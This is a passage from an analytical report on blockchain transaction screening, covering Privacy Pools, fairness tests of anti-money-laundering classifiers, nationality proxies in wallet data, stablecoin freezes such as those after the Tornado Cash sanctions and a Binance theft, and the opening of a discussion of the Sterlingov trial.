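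The test was also easier than real use. The "exchanges" were three random, equal shares of the training data on one computer, whereas real exchanges differ in size, country and clientele. The split between training and test data was random too, with no test on later periods. The comparison covered only federated methods, so it doesn't show how much an exchange gains over training alone. That gain would have to justify the added complexity and any loss of privacy.

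The privacy is also incomplete, because the coordinator may be able to infer whether an address belongs to a particular exchange's data and so learn where Ana has an account. Mao and colleagues treat stronger protections, such as encrypting the updates so that the coordinator sees only their sum, as a separate addition. Even with those protections, AEGIS would keep the exchanges' files private from one another, but Ana's payments would remain on the ledger, where the model uses them to score her.

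### Privacy Pools: proving that money comes from an approved set

*Blockchain Privacy and Regulatory Compliance* (2023) proposes Privacy Pools, a mixer whose users can prove something about where their money came from without revealing which deposit was theirs. Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, and Illum, who worked at Chainalysis, wrote the paper with colleagues.

1. Ana pays into a shared pool on the blockchain. Her wallet generates a secret and publishes a scrambled version of it, from which nobody can recover the original.
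2. A list-maker, which the paper calls an association set provider, examines the deposits and publishes a set of those it approves.
3. Ana waits while other people make deposits.
4. She asks to withdraw to a fresh address and attaches a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of mathematics that establishes a statement without giving away the facts behind it. Here the statement is that she knows the secret for some deposit in the approved set.
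5. She also publishes a one-time code derived from the secret. The pool rejects any code it has seen before, so nobody can withdraw the same deposit twice.
6. The pool's program checks the proof and pays her.

If the pool has 1,000 deposits and the list-maker leaves out 30 that it has traced to a theft, an exchange that later receives Ana's money learns that it came from one of the other 970, but not which one.

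The argument that this will separate honest users from criminals depends on incentives. Honest users lose very little privacy by leaving out the 30 stolen deposits, so they should all be willing to do it. The thief can't produce the same proof, and a withdrawal without one looks suspicious. This reasoning holds if the list is right and honest users behave as expected. But the proof shows Ana and the exchange only that her deposit is on the list, not that the list is accurate.

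A short list can weaken the protection. If the list-maker approves only 20 deposits, Ana hides among 20 people. If two exchanges insist on different lists, and she proves for the same withdrawal that her deposit is on both, observers know that it is one of the deposits the lists have in common. The habits that Béres and colleagues studied still matter, because someone who always pays at the same hours may reveal that addresses on both sides of the pool are hers. A thief who withdraws before the theft is discovered also benefits. The list-maker can remove the stolen deposit, but nobody can tell which withdrawal it paid for, so an exchange would have to ask all the recipients for fresh proofs against the new list.

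Whoever chooses the approved set therefore has much of the power that a screening provider has now. Users can in principle choose among competing lists, but a list is of little use unless exchanges accept it, and they may prefer one from a provider they already pay. Ana would then need the approval of the same company whose score worried her. The company 0xbow, which launched a version of Privacy Pools on Ethereum in 2025, approves deposits to its own pool. A depositor it turns down can take the money back, but only publicly, to the address it came from.

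The list-maker also has to decide how to treat deposits it knows nothing about. It can approve everything except known stolen money, which keeps the crowd large but lets in any thief nobody has reported yet. Or it can approve only deposits from people it has checked. If it has checked 200 of the 1,000 depositors, the other 800 lose their privacy though nobody has accused them of anything, and the 200 must identify themselves to the list-maker to keep theirs.

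## Tests for unequal treatment

A screening system may make mistakes about some groups of users more often than others. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of innocent users overall, it could be flagging 3% of one fifth of them and 0.5% of the rest. Fairness tests check for such differences between groups defined by a protected trait, such as nationality, religion, ethnicity or sex, which the law often forbids companies to use in making decisions.

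### Two ways to be unfair

Suppose an exchange screens 100,000 local customers and 100,000 migrants, and one in a thousand is a criminal in both groups.

| | Locals | Migrants |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals flagged | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Innocent people flagged | 999 of 99,900 | 2,997 of 99,900 |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 3% |
| Precision | 8.3% | 2.9% |

The screen catches as many criminals among migrants as among locals, but it stops three times as many innocent migrants as innocent locals.

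This kind of unfairness is easy to overlook because both rates are low. In *Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models*, Kamalaruban, Drage and colleagues (2024) counted a gap above 0.05 as significant. The gap here, between 3% and 1%, is 0.02, so it would not count. To catch such cases, they also divided each gap by the larger rate, which here gives (3 − 1)/3, or 0.67. In their tests on simulated card payments, several serious differences between men and women appeared only after this step.

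An unequal error rate can also reinforce itself. If the exchange files a suspicious activity report on everyone it flags, its records will show 3,087 reports on migrants and 1,089 on locals, and a new model trained on those reports will learn that migrants are almost three times as risky. Google Cloud's *Evaluate model fairness*, written for banks that use its anti-money-laundering software, lists unjustified "defensive" reports on one group, or unjustified closures of that group's accounts, among the possible causes of unequal error rates.

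A detector can also treat two people differently when they behave in the same way. A trait has a direct effect if changing it would change the result even when behaviour stays the same. It has an indirect effect if it influences behaviour that in turn influences the result.

A detector can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Nationality has no direct effect on a model that flags everyone who buys coins from strangers for cash, but the model will wrongly flag more migrants if they buy coins this way more often because they find it harder to open bank accounts. A company also cannot equalise every measure at once. If migrants offended three times as often as other users, equal recall and equal false-positive rates would produce unequal precision, so the company has to decide which measure matters most.

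### A test on simulated bank payments

In *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms*, Multerer, Inchingolo and colleagues (2026) measured direct and indirect effects separately. They used an IBM simulation of about 5.1 million bank payments over 18 days, of which about 0.1% were laundering. The simulation had no countries, so they assigned one to each account based on its bank's name or, if the name was no help, the currency the bank used most. The country results are therefore artificial and are not evidence about the real countries.

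Country served as the protected trait. The researchers also gave each account an activity score,

M = log(number of payments + 1) + log(value of payments in thousands of dollars + 1),

and treated activity as a legitimate reason for suspicion. They trained XGBoost, a set of decision trees, and two graph networks, GNN-GIN and GNN-PNA, first without the country and activity data and then with them.

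To measure the effect of a country, they compared it with the United States, the largest group in the data:

1. They set the sending country to the United States throughout, gave accounts the activity that a statistical model predicted for it, and recorded how many payments the classifier flagged.
2. They changed the country but kept activity at the American level. The change in the number of flags is the direct effect.
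3. They then changed activity to match the new country. The further change is the indirect effect.

In symbols, if Ŷ(a, M_b) is 1 when the classifier flags a payment with country a and the activity typical of country b, and E is the average over all payments,

direct effect = E[Ŷ(a, M_US)] − E[Ŷ(US, M_US)],

indirect effect = E[Ŷ(a, M_a)] − E[Ŷ(a, M_US)].

With the accounts labelled "India", XGBoost flagged 248 payments per 100,000 in step 1, about 355 in step 2 and about 511 in step 3. Multerer and colleagues divide each increase by the step 1 figure, which gives a direct effect of 0.43 and an indirect effect of 0.63.

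The paper gives the step 1 rates as 0.248, 0.093 and 0.035 without a unit, but they must be percentages. If XGBoost had flagged 24.8% of payments when only 0.1% were laundering, its precision could not have exceeded about 0.4%, but it was 14%.

The next table shows the median size of the direct effect across 21 countries, ignoring whether it raised or lowered the number of flags.

| Model | F1 without added data | F1 with added data | Flags per 100,000 in step 1 | Typical direct effect | Largest direct effect |
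|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.15 | 0.19 | 248 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| GNN-GIN | 0.20 | 0.42 | 93 | 0.39 | 5.90 |
| GNN-PNA | 0.56 | 0.58 | 35 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

GNN-GIN gained most from the added data and had by far the largest direct effects. Multerer and colleagues take this as an example of a trade-off between accuracy and fairness, but three models are weak evidence for one. They also added country and activity together, so it is unclear how much of GNN-GIN's gain came from country. The activity score covers all 18 days, so a model classifying an early payment uses information about later ones, as in the Elliptic dataset.

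GNN-PNA reached an F1 of 0.56 without any country data, well above GNN-GIN's 0.42 with the data. A bank choosing between these two models could have picked one that was both more accurate and fairer. But GNN-PNA's direct effects are small only by comparison. The largest, 0.46, means that changing the country label alone raised the number of flags by almost half.

GNN-GIN's largest effect, 5.90, was for accounts labelled "Saudi Arabia". In the simulation, 0.45% of payments from these accounts were laundering, compared with about 0.1% for most countries, so the model may have learned a real pattern in the data. That would do little to help an honest holder of such an account, because the label alone multiplied the number of flags by almost seven.

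Multerer and colleagues also counted the payments whose result changed when they set the sending country to the United States. XGBoost's result changed for 0.15% of all payments, which they call very small. But XGBoost flagged only about 0.25% of payments in that setting, so the number of changed results was more than half the number of flags. When flags are rare, a change that affects few payments can still affect a large share of the people flagged.

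XGBoost's direct effects were mostly close to zero, but its typical total effect was 0.49, nearly all of it through activity. Whether that is fair depends on whether activity is a good reason for suspicion. Multerer and colleagues point out that international students often have new accounts and make payments across borders, both of which official guidance treats as warning signs. Students flagged for these reasons are inconvenienced just as much, even though the effect is indirect.

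### How nationality could affect a wallet's score

Removing a protected trait from the data may not eliminate a model's bias. When Kamalaruban and colleagues retrained their card-fraud models without the customer's gender, the bias remained, probably because other features were correlated with gender. Such features are called proxies. A blockchain ledger doesn't record nationality, but it contains many possible proxies for it.

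Reuter (2025), in *Decrypting Crypto*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, shows how much the ledger reveals about where people live. Reuter first collected wallets whose region seemed clear. Some had registered a telling name, such as "pijiu", Chinese for beer, which a language model assigned to Asia. Others dealt almost entirely with exchanges that serve one region, such as Indodax in Indonesia. This gave 346,201 wallets, on which Reuter trained a model that used

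- the hours at which a wallet is active, and whether they shift with daylight saving time;
- the exchanges it uses most;
- the tokens and blockchain programs it uses most.

The model chose the right one of five world regions 65% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. A separate model distinguished Chinese wallets from others in Asia and the Pacific with 79% accuracy. The region labels used to score the model were inferred from names and exchanges, and accuracy for Africa and the Middle East was only 46%. Still, a model can learn something about geography from payments alone. On Bitcoin, *Temporal and Geographical Analysis of Real Economic Activities in the Bitcoin Blockchain* (2023) placed businesses in time zones by their activity, although it describes the results as approximate.

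Some of the features and instructions that researchers give their models make it quite plausible that a laundering classifier uses these clues as a substitute for nationality, but no study appears to show that one does.

In *StableAML*, Juvinski, Li and Brini (2026) trained classifiers to separate normal stablecoin wallets from criminal and frozen ones. The normal wallets often dealt with centralised exchanges that check customers' identities, while the illicit ones tended to use automated swap services. The wallet of someone in a country that such exchanges don't serve would therefore resemble the normal group less. Juvinski and colleagues also removed from the normal group any wallet within two or three steps of a known illicit one, to avoid including undetected accomplices. If honest people in a sanctioned country are more likely to be that close to a listed address, the training data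 will include few of their wallets as normal examples.

*RiskTagger* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instructs a language-model agent to treat large transactions outside business hours, "e.g., 2–4 AM", as a sign of laundering. The instruction does not specify a time zone, and blockchains record universal time, in which 2 to 4 AM is 10 AM to noon in Manila. *UniDetect* (2026), another system built on a language model, checks whether an account is more active at night or on weekends, but in much of the Middle East the weekend is Friday and Saturday.

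One group of features in *StableAML* detects repeated transfers of identical value, which would include the remittances of a migrant who sends home $200 every payday. Reuter's estimates suggest that stablecoin payments from Africa and Latin America mostly go to other regions, so a model that treats cross-border transfers as suspicious would burden people there more than North Americans.

**Peer-to-peer trading.** Where banks refuse cryptocurrency business, people often buy and sell coins directly. A busy trader receives money from many strangers and soon pays it out to others. *RiskTagger* also counts this pattern as a warning sign. The trader's customers are then one transaction away from a wallet that looks suspicious.

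Even the choice of stablecoin could lead to unequal treatment. Reuter estimates that USDT makes up 57% of the combined volume of USDT and USDC, the two largest stablecoins, in Africa and the Middle East, but 39% in North America. A classifier that rated USDT payments as slightly riskier would raise the scores of people in poorer regions, even if its designers never considered region.

### Nobody seems to have audited the wallets

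No published audit appears to compare a blockchain classifier's error rates by nationality, region or ethnicity. Such a comparison is difficult because public datasets don't include these traits. Research on ordinary payments often has the same problem. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) warns about biased targeting of vulnerable customers but reports no results by group, because its data contained no protected traits or proxies for them. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a model for finding people who move money for criminals. The model excludes gender and ethnicity but uses age and country of domicile. The paper acknowledges that these could act as proxies and calls for regular review.

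An outside researcher could use a model like Reuter's to guess each wallet's region and then compare error rates. But wrong guesses would hide much of any difference. Suppose the true false-positive rates are 3% and 1% in two regions of equal size, and the guess is right 65% of the time. The researcher would measure

0.65 × 3% + 0.35 × 1% = 2.3% and 0.65 × 1% + 0.35 × 3% = 1.7%,

so a threefold difference would look like a difference of about a third. The guess and the risk score may also rely on the same clues, such as the choice of exchange, which could distort the comparison in either direction. And the researcher would still need to know which flagged wallets were innocent.

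An exchange could do this much better, since it has its customers' identity documents and the outcomes of its own reviews.

### Who loses a bank account

Evidence on account closures comes mainly from banks. It is relevant because exchanges have similar duties, but it can't show the effects of wallet labels and rarely separates the effects of software from those of staff decisions.

The clearest case comes from the Netherlands, where the human rights institute ruled in July 2024 that ING had discriminated against two customers by ordering extra checks because of their foreign surnames (DutchNews, 2025). One case involved a transfer of only €100. A Dutch finance ministry study found that one in ten people reported discrimination by financial institutions, with higher rates among young people and ethnic minorities (DutchNews, *Bank clients do experience discrimination*, 2024). Many complained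 about excessive questions on particular payments.

A survey can't establish that the bank would have treated another customer differently, but counting formal complaints would probably miss many cases. According to a later ministerial letter to the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch upper house, some people don't complain because they expect nothing to happen. The minister reported a slight fall in perceived discrimination, thought it too early to call this a trend, and commissioned repeat surveys for 2026 and 2027.

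In a 2022 US poll by the Institute for Social Policy and Understanding (ISPU), which studies American Muslims, Muslims were the faith group most likely to report banking problems, according to ISPU's *Banking While Muslim*. ISPU's *Crackdown Déjà Vu?* (2024) puts the share of Muslims reporting problems at over 25%, and 30%, apparently of those with problems, cited a suspended or closed personal account. The poll is more useful than most of this evidence because it compared Muslims with other faith groups, but it relied on self-reports.

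The evidence is weaker for migrants. Berry (2026) reports in *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown* that more than 20,000 American consumers had recently lost their accounts abruptly, and that experts blamed the government's immigration policy. The total doesn't show that banks singled out migrants, because that would require knowing the customers' immigration status and the closure rate for non-migrants. If banks did single them out, the cause may have been a policy that a fairness test of a classifier would not detect.

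In a survey of 19 British Muslim charities, described by Buaras in *UK Muslim charities face discriminatory debanking crisis, report warns of humanitarian fallout*, eight (42%) had lost all banking services. Even if the sample was random, the true share could be anywhere from about a fifth to two thirds. Muslim Charities Forum's *Unfair Banking Practices Are Strangling Charities* (2025) cites a report in which over 90% of all charities had banking problems within two years. That is a broader measure than complete loss of service, so comparing the two figures can't show how much worse Muslim charities fare.

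There seem to be no comparable figures for exchange customers or stablecoin holders, including those with ties to sanctioned countries. But a charity or migrant who loses a bank account has good reason to turn to stablecoins and peer-to-peer traders, and a wallet classifier may then assign them a higher risk score for using either.

### What the rules on risky countries justify

Companies can reply that regulators require them to consider geography. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Multerer and colleagues note that official guidance also encourages firms to consider residency and cross-border payments. A Dutch minister told the lower house of parliament that banks must ask about the source of a client's wealth when a transaction involves a state designated as high-risk. A bank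 that ignored geography to treat clients equally would be breaking the law. It might also miss crime, since launderers have reason to prefer countries with weak controls.

That is a good reason to ask about a payment to or from a listed country, but it doesn't justify asking because of a customer's surname, as ING did. The rule the minister described is based on the payment's country, not the customer's origin. The rules also wouldn't excuse the direct effects in the Multerer study, because none of the countries in its data was on the high-risk lists.

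A duty to ask about the source of someone's wealth is also much narrower than permission to close an account or freeze tokens. Stronger measures should require better evidence that they prevent crime, and that evidence is disputed. In DutchNews' *Banks urged to focus money laundering checks on high risk cases* (2026), the Dutch national audit office says that banks' money-laundering checks have major consequences for customers and that it remains unclear whether the system works.

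The reply is weakest for proxies. A company can read a written rule about listed countries, defend it, and change it when FATF updates its lists. FATF released one such update in November 2026, according to a notice from DNB, the Dutch central bank. But if a model has learned to score wallets as riskier when they use a country's exchanges and are active during its waking hours, removing that country from the list won't change the model. The same country may also count twice. If a rule adds 20 points to a wallet's risk score for a listed country, and the model adds 15 more because the wallet uses that country's main exchange during its office hours, the wallet gets 35 points because of where its owner lives, and the report presents 15 of them as suspicious behaviour.

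## Freezes and blocked accounts in practice

A high risk score harms a wallet's owner only when a company acts on it. A stablecoin issuer can freeze the owner's tokens, an exchange can put a hold on the owner's account, and a website can deny the wallet access. News reports tend to call all three actions freezes, but the owner loses something quite different in each case.

### What each kind of block stops

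A stablecoin runs on a program, known as a smart contract, that keeps the table of balances and updates it when a holder sends a signed instruction. The programs behind Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC also contain a blacklist that the issuer controls, as Daodu (2026), in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*, explains. A freeze works like this:

1. The issuer adds Ana's address to the blacklist. It has to do this separately on each blockchain where the token exists.
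2. Ana tries to pay someone, and her wallet sends an instruction with a valid signature.
3. The program finds her address on the blacklist and rejects the instruction. Her balance stays visible on the ledger, but she can't spend it.

The freeze ends when the issuer takes the address off the list. Adding and removing an address are both public transactions, so anyone can see to the minute how long a freeze lasted, though not why it happened.

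The blacklist blocks a whole address, whatever share of its funds is suspect. If Ana holds 5,000 USDC, 50 of which came from a thief, and her address is blacklisted, she loses the use of all 5,000. An address blacklisted for USDC can neither send nor receive it. With USDT, a blacklisted address can't send the token but can still receive it, so if Ana's employer doesn't know about the freeze and pays her salary in USDT, the salary gets stuck too.

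| | Stablecoin freeze | Exchange hold | Website refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The issuer | The exchange | Whoever runs the website |
| What the holder loses | The use of one token at one address | Possibly everything in the account | The use of that website |
| Must the holder be a customer? | No | Yes | No |
| Who can undo it | The issuer | The exchange, unless a court ordered the hold | Whoever runs the website |

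Bitcoin and ether have no issuer, so a stablecoin freeze does not affect them even when they are in the same wallet. Some newer networks, however, can freeze funds themselves in an emergency. Daodu reports that the Security Council of Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, froze 8,425 ether, worth about $19 million, after the Binance theft.

Freezing tokens doesn't transfer them to anyone, and the two issuers handle the transfer differently. According to a forfeiture complaint by the US Department of Justice, Tether "burned" (erased) the tokens at one address under a seizure warrant that a federal judge issued in August 2024. That November it reissued 577,578 USDT to a government-controlled wallet. According to *Binance Hack* (Marquez, 2026), Circle can't move tokens out of a blacklisted address, so it proposes to issue replacements once a court orders forfeiture. The originals would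 presumably stay on the ledger, and Circle would have to exclude them from its count of dollar-backed USDC.

An issuer that freezes someone's tokens by mistake can undo the freeze with one transaction, but if it has burned the tokens, it would have to create new ones for the holder.

### Strangers' money from Tornado Cash

On 8 August 2022, the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, put the mixer Tornado Cash and dozens of its addresses on its sanctions list, which barred Americans from dealing with it. Circle froze about $75,000 of USDC at the listed addresses. Tether did not freeze them, explaining that no American authority had asked it to, and began freezing sanctioned wallets on its own initiative only in December 2023. For about sixteen months, whether funds at a listed address were frozen could therefore depend on which of the two stablecoins they were held in.

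The day after the listing, someone began sending 0.1 ether, less than $200, through Tornado Cash to hundreds of well-known wallets. The recipients included Brian Armstrong, who runs the exchange Coinbase, and the television host Jimmy Fallon. An Ethereum user can't refuse a payment, so each of them now held money from a sanctioned service.

Some websites then blocked recipients. Justin Sun, the founder of the TRON blockchain, complained that the lending service Aave had blocked his wallet from its website after one of these transfers. The Aave team acknowledged that its site had blocked some recipients of the unsolicited money, based on data from the screening provider TRM Labs, and changed how the site handled such cases. Sun's coins stayed where they were, and the lending programs on the blockchain kept running. But such a block can still cause losses, because Aave's borrowers pledge coins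 as security and the program lets others sell those coins if their value drops too far. A borrower who can't reach the site to add more could lose them.

These blocks resulted from a sanctions list and a rule that counted a payment from the mixer against its recipient. Nothing suggests that a learned score was involved, and a rule based on the tainted share of a wallet would have ignored 0.1 ether in most of these cases. The episode is the clearest evidence available that a label can spread to people who did nothing, because everyone could see that strangers had sent the money and the recipients hadn't asked for it.

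In September 2022, OFAC said that its rules technically applied to these transfers, but that it would not prioritise enforcement against recipients who reported them late, provided the money had no other link to sanctions. This made prosecution unlikely, but the statement didn't cover whether websites should let the recipients' wallets in. A cautious operator could interpret it as grounds for either admitting or blocking them.

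The Treasury lifted its sanctions on Tornado Cash on 21 March 2025. A federal appeals court had ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, because nobody owns or controls the mixer's unchangeable programs and so they aren't property it can legally block. The delisting ended the legal ban on using the mixer but did not oblige providers to stop treating past use as a risk.

### The Binance theft

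The theft from the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026 provides the strongest case for fast freezes. *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion* (US Department of Justice, 2026) puts the loss at more than $6 billion and attributes the theft to North Korean actors. Issuers froze more than $2.3 billion within an hour of the alarm, according to *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (Chowdhary, 2026). Ari Redbord of TRM Labs gave much the same account in *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (EconoTimes, 2026).

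| Who froze | Amount |
|---|---|
| Tether | $1.57 billion in USDT |
| Circle | $823 million in USDC at first, later about $1.1 billion |
| Ripple | about $40 million in its stablecoin, RLUSD |
| World Liberty Financial | $27 million in its stablecoin, USD1, and about $2.4 million in another token |
| Arbitrum's Security Council | about $19 million in ether, and 74.6 million Arbitrum tokens |

Binance put the total frozen on blockchains at about $3 billion. The freezes had cut the estimated loss to between $3 billion and $4 billion by 1 November, according to *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack* (Chowdhary, 2026). Most of the frozen money was frozen in the first hour.

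None of these reports mentions a machine-learned score. The issuers acted after Binance raised the alarm, and Circle said it was cooperating with law enforcement. They would have needed very little inference at that stage, since Binance knew which of its own addresses the thieves had emptied and the ledger showed where the money went next. The government's forfeiture complaint covers 36 addresses on 18 blockchains. The addresses held $1.1 billion in total, an average of about $30 million each, and a bystander's wallet would be unlikely to hold that much.

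Daodu nevertheless writes that the wallets frozen after the theft "were not all owned by hackers". No named victim or address supports this, so it remains an allegation, though a plausible one. Suppose Ana sells 3 ether for 6,600 USDT to a stranger who turns out to be one of the thieves. The thief now has ether, which no issuer can freeze, and Ana has the stolen USDT. If Tether then freezes her address, the thief loses nothing and the loss moves from Binance to Ana.

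The record of freezes made in the first hour therefore doesn't show that freezes made days later are sound. As the money moves further, more of it reaches people who gave something in exchange for it, and the issuer has to rely more on clusters, taint rules and judgement to tell them from accomplices.

Binance is also still far from receiving the money. According to Marquez, the government got a temporary restraining order on 12 November, to which Binance and Circle agreed, and asked the court on 23 November to forfeit the USDC to the United States. A court in Abu Dhabi has also issued an order. None of these steps determines who will finally receive the money.

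The theft also raised the issuers' totals. AMLBot, which sells compliance tools, counted 7,268 addresses and about $3.3 billion frozen by Tether from 2023 to 2025, compared with 372 addresses and $109 million by Circle. Adding the Binance freezes, but no others from 2026, brings the totals to at least $4.9 billion for Tether and $1.2 billion for Circle. These figures include any money the issuers have since released or burned. Circle froze about ten times as much after this one theft as in the previous three years, so annual totals reflect the size of thefts more than how readily an issuer freezes funds.

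### Holders who went to court

Conduit, a company that uses stablecoins to move money across more than 100 countries, sued Tether in New York on 5 October 2026. It says that Tether froze $2.76 million in a wallet that served as its operating account and won't release the money or explain why, as Baird (2026), in *Conduit sues Tether over $2.76 million freeze*, reports. InternetUA's *Conduit подала до суду на Tether через заморожені $2,76 млн у USDT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the complaint, gives the sequence of events as Conduit tells it:

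- On 22 April 2025, a customer called Onix stopped using Conduit's platform.
- On 20 May, Conduit created the wallet. Over the next four months it made more than 4,400 transactions worth over $1.1 billion.
- Brazil's federal police, who were investigating Onix and a related company, sent a list of suspect addresses to the T3 Financial Crime Unit, which Tether runs with TRON and TRM Labs.
- Tether then picked out further wallets itself. Conduit believes that this is how its address came to be included.
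- On 24 September 2025, Tether froze the wallet.
- On 19 August 2026, after months of requests, Conduit's lawyers gave Tether five working days to release the money. Conduit says it got no answer.

Conduit also says that the police confirmed they had never flagged the wallet, that a Brazilian court confirmed the company was not under investigation, and that the wallet never held any of Onix's money. It says it has lost business, dismissed staff and closed offices. It wants the tokens back, damages of at least the same value, and the profits Tether has made on the reserves backing them.

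This is one side's case, and no court has ruled on it. Tether may have had information that Conduit doesn't know about, or a confidential request from another police force. But the dates are specific, and a court can check them. If the ledger shows no money passing from Onix to the wallet, Tether will need another reason for the freeze.

For screening, the most important claim in the complaint is that Tether added wallets to the police list. If that is true, the police request prompted Tether's search, but Tether used its own method to select this wallet. That method might have been a learned score, a fixed rule about contact with listed addresses, or an analyst's reading of a diagram. Almost any of these would put a payments company at risk of being selected, because its wallet deals with many strangers and so is only a step or two from many suspects.

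Two Thai businessmen sued Tether over $42.4 million in September 2026. Their claims are allegations, and Tether's reason for acting against the men is unknown.

A shorter freeze followed in October 2026, when the vaults of THORChain were blocked and released on the same day. THORChain is a network for swapping coins between blockchains without an exchange, and its vaults hold the coins used in the swaps. The reason for the freeze is unknown. A vault pools many people's money, so even a correct suspicion about one deposit can hold up everyone else's. The quick release shows that a block can end within hours. If Conduit's account of a year without an explanation is right, that makes the delay harder to excuse on practical grounds.

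### 27,304 addresses in Colorado

Exchanges have also frozen customers' accounts under court order. On the day of the Binance theft, a federal judge in Colorado signed a temporary order in a lawsuit against Huione Group and Xinbi, two networks that the plaintiffs accuse of laundering criminal money. According to CoinLab's *Binance freezes accounts under US court order, innocents hit* (2026), the order required Binance and another exchange, OKX, to freeze accounts linked to 27,304 addresses on TRON. The court later extended the order to 17 December, for a total of at least 49 days.

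These are deposit addresses. An exchange usually assigns one to each customer, so a list of them is close to a list of people. One user in China described losing access to 332,871 yuan, about $47,000. Binance's support staff first told the user that a review would take 7 to 14 days, then that it could take 30 days or more. Another trader reportedly can't access about 400,000 USDT. Both reports come from the users themselves, and CoinLab had seen no court documents about either.

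Binance conceded on 23 November that the order might affect unrelated accounts. It added that it was not a party to the case, could not lift the freeze on its own, and did not regard the freeze as a final finding about anyone's conduct. The deadline for owners to object was 24 November, so anyone who first understood the situation from Binance's statement had about a day to respond.

Both exchanges imposed these holds because a court ordered them to. The list of 27,304 addresses came from exhibits to the plaintiffs' filing, and it is not known how the plaintiffs compiled it. If they followed payments outward from Huione's wallets, the list could include addresses of people who had merely sold coins to a Huione customer. Even if 99% of the addresses belonged on the list, about 273 would not.

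### Where a model might have come in

| Case | What set off the block | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients of Tornado Cash money | A sanctions list and a fixed rule about contact with it | Varied by website |
| Binance theft | The victim's alarm, with law enforcement involved | From 29 October 2026, with forfeiture pending |
| Accounts in the Colorado case | A court order, with a list from the plaintiffs | At least 49 days |
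| Conduit | Allegedly a police list to which Tether added wallets by an unknown method | More than a year, according to Conduit |
| Thai businessmen | Unknown | Unknown |
| THORChain | Unknown | Less than a day |

No learned score is known to have caused any of these blocks. That offers only limited reassurance to people who worry mainly about classifiers freezing wallets on their own. A court order or police request shows who gave the instruction, but not how an address got onto the list. Investigators compile such lists with the providers' tracing tools, so a score could have brought Conduit's wallet to an analyst's attention without appearing in the public record.

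An account holder who doesn't know whether a fixed rule or a model's score triggered a freeze can't tell which kind of mistake to look for. If it was a rule, the holder can show that the payment in question was unsolicited or never happened. To contest a score, the holder would need to know which features raised it.

### Delay against error

Supporters of fast freezing have a good argument, because stolen stablecoins stay within an issuer's reach only until the thief swaps them for something else, which can take minutes. Redbord said that further recovery from Binance's attackers depends on finding the money at exchanges in time for the authorities to secure it. By contrast, the holder gets everything back when a wrong freeze ends. If the choice is between a theft victim losing money for good and an innocent holder waiting a day, the issuer should freeze.

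The argument depends on the wait being short. Suppose there is a probability p that a wallet belongs to a thief, that it holds V dollars, and that s is the chance the money would disappear without a freeze. An innocent holder loses c dollars for each day without access, and a review that always gets the right answer takes d days. The freeze then does more good than harm, on average, if

p × s × V > (1 − p) × c × d.

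Only the right side grows each day. In an example with invented figures, a wallet holds $10,000, the money has an 80% chance of disappearing without a freeze, and a freeze costs an innocent holder $100 a day.

| Chance that the wallet is the thief's | Longest review that still does more good than harm |
|---|---|
| 90% | 720 days |
| 50% | 80 days |
| 8% | 7 days |

The wallets that received money directly from Binance belong in the top row or above it. The bottom row uses the precision from the earlier example of a million wallets. A freeze based on a flag that weak might be defensible for a week but not for a year.

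The calculation treats a dollar lost by a theft victim as equal to a dollar lost by an innocent holder. Many people would consider the holder's loss worse because the issuer inflicts it, and weighting it more heavily would shorten every period in the table. It also matters whether the victim can recover the loss without a freeze. Binance has promised to cover its users' losses from its emergency fund and its own resources, but for a pensioner who has lost savings to a scam, the freeze may be the only way to get the money back.

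An issuer bears neither of these costs. It keeps earning interest on the dollars behind frozen tokens, as it does with any others, but the holder of frozen tokens can't end this by redeeming them. At an assumed annual rate of 4%, Conduit's $2.76 million would earn Tether about $110,000 a year. That sum is trivial for Tether and isn't evidence of bad faith, but the issuer has no financial reason to hurry a review.

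### Why cases can't give a rate

Cases like these can show that a harm happens. For example, strangers sent Tornado Cash money to people who hadn't asked for it, and websites turned some of those people away. Combined with the ledger, cases can also show how long a freeze lasted. If Conduit is right about its address, anyone can confirm the date of the freeze without relying on Conduit or Tether.

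Lawsuits can't show how often innocent people lose access to their money. Two lawsuits against Tether equal about 0.03% of the 7,268 addresses it froze from 2023 to 2025, but the true share of mistakes could be many times higher, or lower. Someone with $300 in a frozen wallet won't hire a lawyer in New York, and someone whose money came back after a week has little reason to. Some of those who do sue may have handled criminal money.

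The number of addresses that issuers later removed from their blacklists doesn't show how many freezes were mistakes. An issuer may lift a freeze because it made a mistake, because the police no longer need the money held, or because the owner reached a settlement, and the ledger records the same kind of transaction in each case.

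## Wallet labels as evidence in court

People whose money has been frozen by an issuer or exchange seldom learn how their addresses were selected. A criminal defendant in the United States can learn much more, because the prosecution's experts must explain their methods and answer the defence's questions under oath. The fullest public test of a screening provider's method so far is *United States v. Sterlingov*, the prosecution of Roman Sterlingov for running the mixer Bitcoin Fog.

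### The case against Sterlingov

American authorities arrested Sterlingov, a citizen of Russia and Sweden, at Los Angeles airport in April 2021. According to L33tz and Baydakova, the government says Bitcoin Fog handled close to $336 million in bitcoin, of which $78 million (about 23%) had links to Silk Road and other dark markets.

The trial raised two separate questions: whether Sterlingov ran Bitcoin Fog, and how much criminal money went through it. The prosecution's evidence that he ran it included materials from his possession, forum posts and records of internet connections. To show how much criminal money was involved, the prosecution relied heavily on Reactor, Chainalysis's investigation software. According to Money Laundering News, a law firm's blog, Luke Scholl of the FBI and Elizabeth Bisbee of Chainalysis, both experts in the case, used Reactor to attribute more than 900,000 addresses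 to Bitcoin Fog. They also traced payments between the mixer, several dark markets and Sterlingov.

Reactor groups addresses in three ways:

- Heuristic 1 is the co-spend heuristic.
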